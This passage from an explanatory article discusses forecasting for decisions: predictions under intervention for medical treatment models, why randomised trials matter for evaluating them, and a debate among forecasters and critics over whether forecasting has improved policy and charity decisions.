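If $h$ is 0.05, it should treat the patients with fast-growing tumours, who gain 0.2, but not the others, who gain nothing. This is again the best response, except that the probability of each outcome now depends on the action.

Statisticians call such forecasts *predictions under intervention*, and they are harder to obtain than ordinary ones. The first hospital had treated everyone, so its records contain no information about survival without radiotherapy. Where doctors treated only some patients, they probably chose them for reasons that also affect survival, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix up the effect of the treatment with the effects of those reasons. Calibration is also harder to check, because nobody sees what would have happened to each patient under the other choice. A trial that assigns treatment at random avoids both problems.

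Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether an existing model helps with a *cluster randomised trial*, which gives randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced gives weaker evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time. The researchers criticise American and European regulators for planning to monitor medical AI mainly by its predictive performance.

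### Forecasts for policy

Policymakers may not know which outcome they need a forecast of. James Newport writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026) that senior officials often can't tell which risks to look at, while forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of questions that nobody in government has asked. Newport was a policy adviser at the British Treasury and now runs the Swift Centre, which provides forecasting workshops to governments and companies.

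In Newport's account, a minister gains little from a forecast that is two percentage points more accurate. A bare percentage may not even reach the minister, because officials are likely to send it back as too technical. Numbers are useful mainly because they reveal disagreements that words like "likely" hide. If two people in a meeting find that their estimates are 40 points apart, they can find out why, which Newport considers more valuable than the accuracy of either estimate.

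Much of this fits the theory. Moving a forecast from 57 to 53 percent matters only to someone whose threshold for acting lies between those numbers. Two calibrated forecasters who are 40 points apart must be using different information, so it is worth finding out what each of them knows. But Newport's evidence is personal experience, and the essay has no measurements of whether decisions improve when officials discuss their disagreements.

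According to *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, a forecast matters only if its question bears on an important decision, the forecast is accurate and trusted, and the people deciding are willing to use it. Calibration helps only with making the forecast accurate and trusted.

One reader told Newport that forecasting sounded great but they had no idea how an animal charity could use it. Another pointed out that an animal welfare fund already forecasts the results of its grants. Newport answered that nearly all of a charity's decisions depend on two predictions: what the world will be like, and which interventions would change it most. The second requires forecasting what would happen under each possible action, which an ordinary forecast of events does not do. A third reader suggested forecasting whether cultured meat will become viable, since a large shift away from factory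 farming would make campaigns to reform it less valuable.

Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, estimates in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. He sees no decisions that are demonstrably better as a result. He thinks forecasting's supporters are looking for problems to apply it to, when they should start with a problem and then look for a suitable tool.

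The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received tens of millions of dollars in grants, replied that its work had informed important decisions but that many details were confidential. Another reader objected that informing a decision is not the same as improving it. The organiser of the essay prize that Newport and Abramovitch both entered also disagreed with Abramovitch, but acknowledged in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* that it can be hard to make a platform both a satisfying game for traders and a source of useful information for the people asking the questions.

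Most participants in the discussion have a stake in the answer, as several admit, and none produced the kind of evidence that van Amsterdam and colleagues ask for in medicine. A researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, wrote that she knew of no randomised trials testing whether forecasts improve organisations' decisions, although she was working on one.
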